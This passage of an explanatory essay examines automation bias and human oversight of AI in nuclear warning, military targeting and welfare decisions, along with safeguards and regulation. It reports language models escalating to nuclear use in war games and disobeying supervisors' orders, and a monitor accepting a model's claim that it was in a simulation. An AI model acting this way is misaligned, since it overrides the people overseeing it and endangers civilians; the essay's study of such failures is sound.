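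A false warning can lead each side to take precautions that alarm the other. After the alarms of 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with their own, causing a "chain reaction". An unnamed US defence official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already complained to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

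To see how such a loop could work, suppose each visible precaution by one state makes an attack seem ten times as likely to the other. A leader who first put the chance at one in a million would put it at about one in 100 after four precautions. A single false alarm would then make an attack seem 99% certain, even if neither side had planned one. Faster warning systems would leave less time between these steps, making the rivals more tightly coupled, like the trading programs in the 2010 market crash.

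Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, and they write that accidents between states have often raised tensions without leading to escalation. Leaders also have very strong reasons to hesitate before starting a nuclear war. But the historical record is too short to rule out a serious risk. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the world would have had about a 46% chance of avoiding one in the 77 years since the first Soviet nuclear test.

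### Language models in simulated crises

Officials may use language models to summarise intelligence or propose options in a crisis, so researchers have tested how the models behave in simulated crises. In an early experiment in 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models run simulated nations for 14 days, with 27 possible actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that all five were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases nuclear. Xu and colleagues reported in 2025 that some of the 12 newer models they tested launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders.

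Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action that did not have to match it. The options ranged from surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

| Model | Reached at least the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached at least the level of a strategic nuclear threat | Reached full-scale nuclear war |
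|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic weapons threaten an enemy's homeland. The first column may overstate actual use, because it appears to include players who went straight to threatening a strategic strike. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering. When one side took a nuclear-level action, including a threat, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

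Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally, the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one. Only that player knew, so opponents could not tell an accident from a deliberate act. At least one accident happened in 86% of games. Some models planned to exploit the impression that their own accident had made. Both of GPT-5.2's full-scale nuclear wars came from accidents, but the program was escalating actions that were already extreme.

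Time pressure seemed to make escalation much more likely. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This looks worrying for missile warning, where every decision has a deadline. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may explain part of the increase, and GPT-5.2 played only a few games of each kind.

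A much larger test found far more restraint. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), eight models gave about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. On questions about a crisis or conflict, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, but every model chose to use them in less than 2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later version of the model in Payne's games, never chose to use them.

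Different counting methods explain only part of this gap. Payne counted games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. If a model used nuclear weapons on 2% of turns, it would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, well below the rates Payne found. The rest of the gap may arise because the models in Payne's games faced an opponent who escalated, had a game to win and could choose from a longer list of nuclear options. A model that seems cautious when it answers one question may therefore behave differently in a long crisis.

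The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and got the same answer every time for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. When the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, three of the eight models chose nuclear options significantly more often.

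These experiments are weak evidence of how a model would handle a false alarm. Jensen and colleagues did not let the models ask for more information, as officers did in 1979 to expose the error. The models also made their choices alone, whereas a model in actual use would advise people who could reject its recommendation.

Few studies compare language models with people. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US–China crisis, without nuclear options. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Those models are now old, and neither Payne's games nor the benchmark included human players, so it is unclear whether newer models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons in a simulation.

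### Could AI make nuclear war less likely?

AI might prevent some false alarms from reaching a leader. Agahi describes proposals for software that would compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles or look for signs that a sensor is faulty. The first kind might have recognised the sunlight that fooled the Soviet satellite, and the second might have caught the strange messages from NORAD's faulty chip. Horowitz and colleagues also argue that automation, if used well, could process information faster and give leaders more time to decide.

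If AI cut a warning system's false alarms from one day in 10,000 to one in 100,000, a country would have one about every 274 years instead of every 27. But each remaining alarm would be more convincing. If leaders put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 before an alarm, an alarm from the better system would make an attack seem 99% certain instead of 91%. That confidence would be justified only if the lower false alarm rate also held in a crisis. Officers who had never seen the system fail might also stop looking for errors.

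Testing such a system would be difficult because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack. Developers can use missile tests and simulations, but a war might look different, and an enemy might try to deceive the sensors. Agahi adds that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which requires knowledge of the political and military situation.

AI that merges all sensor data into one picture could remove the safeguard that worked in 1979. Officers caught that year's false warning because they could compare NORAD's display with data that had not passed through NORAD's computers. A merged picture would be safer if officers could still see each source separately.

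If AI cuts the time needed to analyze a warning from six minutes to two, leaders could spend the other four checking the warning or asking the rival government what is happening. But they could instead launch sooner, or their rivals could respond to the faster system by speeding up their own.

### Promises to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have committed, in differing terms, to having humans make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list them as the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea are not on their list. US President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping endorsed the principle together in November 2024.

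Xi and President Donald Trump discussed AI again at the White House in September 2026. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that China affirmed in its summary of the meeting that "AI must be kept under human control". The US announced regular talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents in its own summary. Such a channel could help a government explain an accident before its rival reacts, but the agreement has no means of verification or enforcement. New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian nuclear warheads, had already expired in February 2026.

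Governments also have not agreed on what human control means. Tianjiao Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, has urged the United States and China to adopt a shared definition so that they can't use the same words to justify different levels of automation. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for turning the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

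A promise about who makes the final decision doesn't cover the information behind that decision. A president could order a launch based only on an AI system's mistaken assessment, and the state would still have kept its promise. Commanders also had the final say when they approved the strike on the school in Minab.

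## Which safeguards interrupt the chain

Required human approval comes late in the chain, after people have entered the data and software has produced an answer. Other safeguards act earlier, by improving the data and the reviewer's habits, or later, by limiting how far an error spreads and helping people repair it sooner. Researchers have tested few of them in working organisations, so much of the case for them comes from past failures and simple arithmetic.

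### Keeping wrong data out

An expiry date makes a record unusable after a set time unless someone confirms it. If entries on a police list of stolen cars lapsed after 30 days, a camera would not flag a recovered car months later. But an entry could also lapse while the car was still missing.

US targeting data had no effective limit of this kind. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the main target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system, but its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

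If target records expired after two years, someone would have had to confirm the Minab record at least four times between 2016, when the school already had its own entrance, and the strike. That might not have been enough, because staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. An expiry date works only if each review ends in a corrected record or a confirmation based on recent evidence. It also has to block use of the record, because flags on old Iranian records only warned commanders, who reportedly approved some strikes anyway.

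The checks would require few staff, but those staff may be hard to hire. Checking each building in a database of 50,000 every two years would mean 25,000 checks a year. At 10 minutes each, they would take about 4,200 hours, or two to three full-time staff. Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that as early as 2017, he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

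An automatic cross-check compares a record with another source and sends disagreements to a person. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps. Suppose 5 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the check flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. It would flag 4 wrong targets and about 50 right ones, and a person spending ten minutes on each could examine all 54 in nine hours. The British tax authority's pilot gives some evidence that such checks help, since a check against payroll records cleared some people before they received a letter.

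A cross-check between two sources fails if both copied the same mistake. An enemy could also label a base as a school on a public map, which is a reason to let a person decide when the sources disagree.

People who notice an error also need a way to get the record changed. In a July letter to the defense secretary about the Minab strike, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards. One possible safeguard is to suspend a target until someone resolves the concern. Under that rule, the analyst's 2019 note could have led to the target's suspension, but only if the note had reached the target database.

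### Helping people judge the answer

Training should teach people when a system tends to fail. The cadet study covered in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* did not test a training course, so the headline overstates the evidence. Michael Horowitz, one of the study's researchers, told Defense One that training "could be effective" and that the cadets are probably not representative of the military. A proper test would randomly assign soldiers to a course and measure how many caught wrong advice from an AI some months later.

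Tesla's attempts to keep drivers attentive show the limits of warnings without training. US regulators examined nearly 1,000 crashes and found that foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal ones. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles for a software update that added more prominent alerts and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues note that the update came with no training or certification, that drivers could easily ignore the instructions, and that regulators opened a new investigation into it four months later. They recommend qualification standards for users. They also cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable system tended to carry their trust in it over to others, so training on one product may not suit the next.

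Reviewers can also decide before they see the AI's answer, which gives them something to compare it with and keeps it from shaping their first impression. The young civilians in the aircraft experiment worked in this order but still switched to the AI's answer in an estimated 18% of cases where it was wrong. No group in that experiment saw the AI's answer first, so the experiment can't show how much the order helped.

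When a person and a machine judge the same case separately, sending disagreements to a third person protects better than sending them back to the first reviewer. Suppose the machine is wrong in 1% of yes-or-no decisions, the person is wrong in 10%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, they would disagree 108 times. Nine of those disagreements would expose an error by the machine, and both would be wrong in only one case. This requires a full human judgement on every case plus 108 further reviews, which makes sense for air strikes and arrests but not for thousands of routine security alerts. The person and the machine could still both be misled if they rely on the same outdated record.

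Explanations can improve or worsen reliance on AI. In the National Intelligence University's research, experienced professionals did better with good explanations. But a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, as when a monitor accepted Claude Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation.

An explanation probably helps most when it gives the reviewer something to check. A reviewer who sees "Naval facility, according to an image from 2013" knows to look for a newer image, while one who sees only "Naval facility, high confidence" has nothing to check. Reviewers also need time to look and the knowledge to interpret what they find.

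### Checking the reviewers

A cap on cases keeps the workload within the time available. Ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on 10-minute checks can handle 360 cases a day. An organisation that receives 1,000 a day has to hire more reviewers, delay the remaining cases or drop them. Delay is usually safe when the next step is an arrest or the loss of a benefit, but it can be dangerous with security alarms, because an attack continues while the alarm waits for review.

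A war would put enormous pressure on such a cap. Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), which draws on the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Checking 5,000 targets at 10 minutes each would take 70 people 12 hours. Managers could get around a cap by deciding that two minutes is enough for a check, so the rule has to set the time per case as well as the number of cases.

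Neither measure shows whether reviewers catch anything. Managers can find out by planting errors and counting how many reviewers miss. Airports do this with X-ray software that inserts images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags. If reviewers miss 40 of 100 planted errors, their miss rate is probably between 30% and 50%. If they miss 8 of only 20, it could be from about 20% to 60%.

Planted errors may also keep people alert. A reviewer who handles 200 cases a day from a system that is wrong once in 1,000 cases will meet a real error about once a week. Planting two errors a day would give the reviewer something to find every day.

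The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. In the experiment with company emissions, people missed far more figures that broke a rule than misspelled ones, so a manager who planted only misspellings would overestimate how well the reviewers were doing. The software must also remove every planted case before anyone acts on it, since a fictional target left in could lead to a real strike.

Another check is a reviewer assigned to argue against the recommendation using separate data. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes earlier US safeguards that worked partly this way, including several sources of intelligence, teams that advised on the civilian environment, and confirmation that a target was a lawful military objective before anyone approved the strike.

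The opposing reviewer adds little if both sides read the same database or if commanders treat the objection as a formality. Commanders may also skip the review entirely. US doctrine includes target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether Central Command used it before the strikes on Iran.

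### Is it better to halve the error rate or the miss rate?

Suppose a benefits agency makes 10,000 decisions a day (N), of which 2% are wrong (e). Its reviewers miss half of those errors (m), and each missed error costs a family $500 (h).

| Change | Errors a day | Share missed | Missed errors | Harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 50% | 100 | $50,000 |
| Halve the error rate | 100 | 50% | 50 | $25,000 |
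| Halve the miss rate | 200 | 25% | 50 | $25,000 |
| Halve the error rate, but reviewers become less alert | 100 | 70% | 70 | $35,000 |

Halving either rate halves the harm if the other stays the same. But if reviewers find fewer errors and start to skip checks, the miss rate might rise from 50% to 70%. The new software would then save $15,000 a day instead of $25,000, a 40% smaller gain. The agency would still be better off than before. Even if reviewers stopped checking altogether, 100 errors would get through, the same number as with the old software.

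If the agency halved the miss rate by telling reviewers to be suspicious, they might also start to reject 1% of the 9,800 correct outputs, which would add 98 wrong decisions a day. If each of those also cost $500, the total harm would be $74,000 a day, which is worse than doing nothing. A safeguard that gives reviewers better evidence is therefore preferable to one that only makes them more doubtful.

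Better software helps even in cases nobody checks, but better review can catch faults the engineers don't know about, including those an adversary creates. An agency could get more from a software upgrade by planting errors for reviewers to catch before and after it, to see whether they had relaxed.

### Limiting how far an error spreads

A staged release sends new software to a small group first and to everyone else only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike began releasing its rule updates this way after its 2024 outage. The first group has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If a fault affects 1 case in 1,000 at random, a trial of 100 cases has only a 10% chance of including an affected case, while a trial of 3,000 has a 95% chance.

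A pilot's size doesn't help if nobody looks for the right kind of failure. A computer crash is obvious within minutes, but a miscalculated debt looks like any other until someone investigates it. Australia ran pilots before it expanded Robodebt, but did not discover from them that averaging was unlawful. A pilot also needs to test the version that people will go on to use. The British tax authority dropped the payroll check after its pilot, so it launched a version it had never tried.

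Varied systems reduce the chance of one fault affecting everyone. The gain may be modest, since even nine models from seven developers were equivalent to only about two independent judges. Variety also burdens the people who operate the machines. Kahn and colleagues compare how Airbus and Boeing design cockpit automation and conclude that each approach carries its own risks, and that both need consistent design and clear communication. An organisation could try to keep its screens and controls the same while varying the models and data behind them.

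Narrow permissions limit the damage an AI agent can do, just as a staged release limits the damage from a faulty update. An agent that can reach only a test copy of a database can't delete the live one. The owner still has to test the barrier, because several AI developers relied on an outside company to isolate their test environments and later found that they weren't isolated.

### Stopping and repairing the damage

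A shut-off helps only if someone knows when to use it and has the authority to. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test that led to the Hugging Face attack in June, but they advised continuing it. Rules set beforehand might have helped, such as one that ends the test after any unexplained access to another network. Shutting down a system can also cause harm if a hospital or power company depends on it, so such organisations need to practise working without it.

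An appeal process should pause the penalty while someone independent examines the case. It should also trace the error to its cause. Suppose 1,000 people receive a wrong debt, 100 appeal and all 100 win. If the agency corrects only those cases, 900 wrong debts remain. To reach the people who never complained, a rule should require the agency to review every similar case after a few appeals succeed on the same ground. In Robodebt, a tribunal repeatedly identified the error, but no such rule existed.

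Incident reports can warn other organisations about a fault. California's frontier AI law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. These duties apply to companies that build the most capable models, so they would not have required a report from a police force that arrested the wrong person, a welfare agency that invented debts or the military command that struck the school in Minab.

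Hudson proposes a stronger rule for the military in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). When there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the rule would require a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation of the system's role. It would not assume that a crime had occurred or ban military AI.

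A suspension could deprive an army of an important tool in the middle of a war. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so even a partial suspension could have slowed the campaign considerably. An enemy might also fake evidence of civilian deaths to trigger one. How well the safeguard works would depend largely on who decides whether the evidence is credible and which missions count as comparable. The demand for a public explanation is easier to defend, because the Pentagon had still not released its report on Minab months after nearly completing it.

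In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (RAND, 2026), Jackson accepts Charles Perrow's view that some accidents are inevitable and argues that countries and companies should judge AI by its benefits minus the losses from failures. On this view, the ability to recover is a competitive advantage.

Suppose one company gains $100 million a year from AI but loses $40 million a year to accidents. A rival starts two years later and gains the same amount each year, but loses only $10 million because it recovers faster. Six years after the first company started, both have a net gain of $360 million, and the rival then pulls ahead. Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical too, so they show that this could happen but not how likely it is. He does cite a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which only one in five companies using AI said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

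### The rule that a human must approve

The best argument for human approval is that a person may have knowledge the machine lacks. Stanislav Petrov knew that an attack with five missiles made little sense, and West Fargo police reportedly declined to charge Angela Lipps because nothing supported the face match. A person can also weigh moral considerations. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas (2026) reports that experts told CNN that people should never let machines decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Unlike software, a named official can also answer to a court.

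The Pentagon relies heavily on this rule. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Lyngaas explains that the law makes commanders responsible for their decisions to use lethal force but does not explicitly limit where they may use AI in the process leading up to those decisions.

Critics reply that approval can become a habit. Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared. He had little idea why the software had chosen them, so his approval would have caught few errors even though it satisfied the rule.

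Approval can also shift the blame to someone who had little chance of preventing the harm. Kahn and colleagues quote the transport researcher David Zipper on a widely repeated claim that human error alone causes 94% of US road crashes. Zipper says that blaming road users implies that nobody else could have prevented the crashes, including the people who designed the cars and roads. In the same way, an agency that buys a poor system and gives its staff 20 seconds per case can blame whoever clicked "accept", which gives managers less reason to fix the system.

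Both sides could be right about different workplaces, and an organisation can use its own records to help work out which kind it is. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases, the chance that 1,000 cases contain no errors is about 1 in 23,000, so a reviewer who has approved all 1,000 has almost certainly missed something. A complete lack of rejections is a strong sign that approval means little, although rejections alone don't prove good judgement, since the reviewer may be rejecting the wrong cases.

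Human approval is worth supporting when the reviewer has time, separate information and the freedom to refuse. When these are missing, an organisation would often do better to handle fewer cases or improve the data than to add another approver.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the main law meant to make human oversight effective. Its rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, asylum and education. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

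The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that develops a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, halt it safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The article does not generally require a person to approve each output.

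The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as a police face search. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But this requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Many wrongful arrests after face matches could therefore fall within the exception. Even where the requirement applies, two officers who compare the same similar faces may make the same mistake.

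*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) says that the Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The paper identifies several weaknesses in the law. The duty concerning automation bias falls explicitly on the provider, although the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls many of the causes, such as workload and working conditions. A provider might also put a warning in the manual and consider the duty fulfilled, although a warning alone would probably achieve little.

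Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 14 more strictly. Because it requires oversight to be effective, they think providers should have to take measures that actually reduce automation bias. The Act separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They think this duty can include making overseers aware of the bias.

Enforcement would still be difficult. Showing that a reviewer was biased takes many decisions, because a single wrong approval could be an ordinary mistake, and re-creating the workplace as an experiment after the event would cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers had been told and how long they spent on each decision. Routine tests with planted errors could supply better evidence, because they would give a regulator a miss rate measured before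 the dispute began.

Sometimes people can't agree on the right answer. For example, the provider of a hiring system promises that the selection rate for women will be at least 80% of the rate for men. The system picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This breaks the provider's rule, but picking one more woman would have satisfied it, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the provider's percentage. When people can't tell whether the output was wrong, they also can't tell whether the overseer was wrong to accept it.

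The law could also make overseers too distrustful of AI. A provider that fears a fine for automation bias might design its system to encourage doubt, and Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite error, algorithm aversion. Overseers might then reject correct outputs, which would harm the deployer and the people affected.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets them to start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as policing and asylum, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law. It explains that the technical standards companies need were late. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened the Act's training duty, so organisations must take measures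 to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

### The gap in US rules on military AI

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that select or attack targets with some degree of autonomy, but not software that recommends targets to a person. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, calls this a critical gap. The paper argues that policymakers have wrongly presumed such software leaves human judgement intact, when it shapes the options before a commander sees them.

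The proposals would extend the directive to decision-support systems. The Pentagon would name one person accountable for each engagement, require careful human review of every AI-generated target at every stage, keep readable records of the system's reasoning, and review the software's legality as it does for weapons. The proposals also include more testing, reliability standards for purchasing, and better training for operators and commanders.

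Some of these safeguards would be easier to carry out than others. Records and tests would help investigators even in a fast campaign. Careful review at every stage would take far more people, about 70 reviewers per stage for the 5,000 targets a day that Maven can process. Without them, the Pentagon would have to accept fewer targets or weaker reviews. Naming an accountable person could worsen the problem of misplaced blame if that person has no power to slow the process down.

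The laws of war already apply to every strike, whatever software staff used to prepare it, but they also applied at Minab. They make a commander responsible for verifying a target, but they set no maximum age for its record and no minimum time for the check.

### US targeting after February 2026

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April, weeks after the Minab strike, and did not announce the change. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text contains more on reducing civilian harm. The text also anticipates systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate actions now. It says future wars may require completely autonomous systems, warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas", and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

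The difference between initiating and monitoring matters most when a person is distracted. If a human has to start an attack, nothing happens while they are looking elsewhere, but if they only monitor, the attack goes ahead, as it could with the Patriot missile system in automatic mode. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The Joint Staff said the revision came out of a process lasting several years, so it may owe little to the war with Iran.

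Central Command made more specific changes after Minab. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says the command added public data sources to track where civilians are and made dozens of adjustments to Maven. AI will now check additional data to determine how a building is used. This directly addresses the error at Minab, because public sources had shown a school there for years.

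The military's civilian-protection centre lost most of its staff and scrapped a records database while it was developing an AI assistant to speed up its work, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports that a defence official called Maven a "better layer of protection" for civilians. Nobody has published a comparison that supports this, and Shabibi found no evidence that early versions of Maven reduced harm in Somalia.

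Critics object that the Pentagon is using more AI to check AI. The objection is strongest when the checker relies on the same data as the system it checks, because an outdated record will mislead both. It is weaker when the checker uses recent images or public maps, as Central Command's reportedly does. A program that finds a school's website adds information the old record lacked, even if another program chose the target.

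There is also the effect on staff. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old data before it had any such function, and they may check even less now that it has one. Suppose staff working alone catch half of all wrong targets, and that their misses are independent of the software's:

| Who checks the targets | Share of wrong targets that get through |
|---|---|
| Staff alone | 50% |
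| Staff, plus software that catches 40% | 30% |
| Software that catches 40%, because staff stop checking | 60% |
| Software that catches 90%, because staff stop checking | 10% |

Very good software would be an improvement even if it made people careless, but mediocre software could leave civilians in more danger than before, even if it caught some errors and looked like a success. The Pentagon could find out which it has by adding known schools and hospitals to a practice target list and counting how many the software and the staff each catch. It has published no such test. The Russian summary reports that some defence officials and experts privately warn that the chance of another strike like Minab's is still high.
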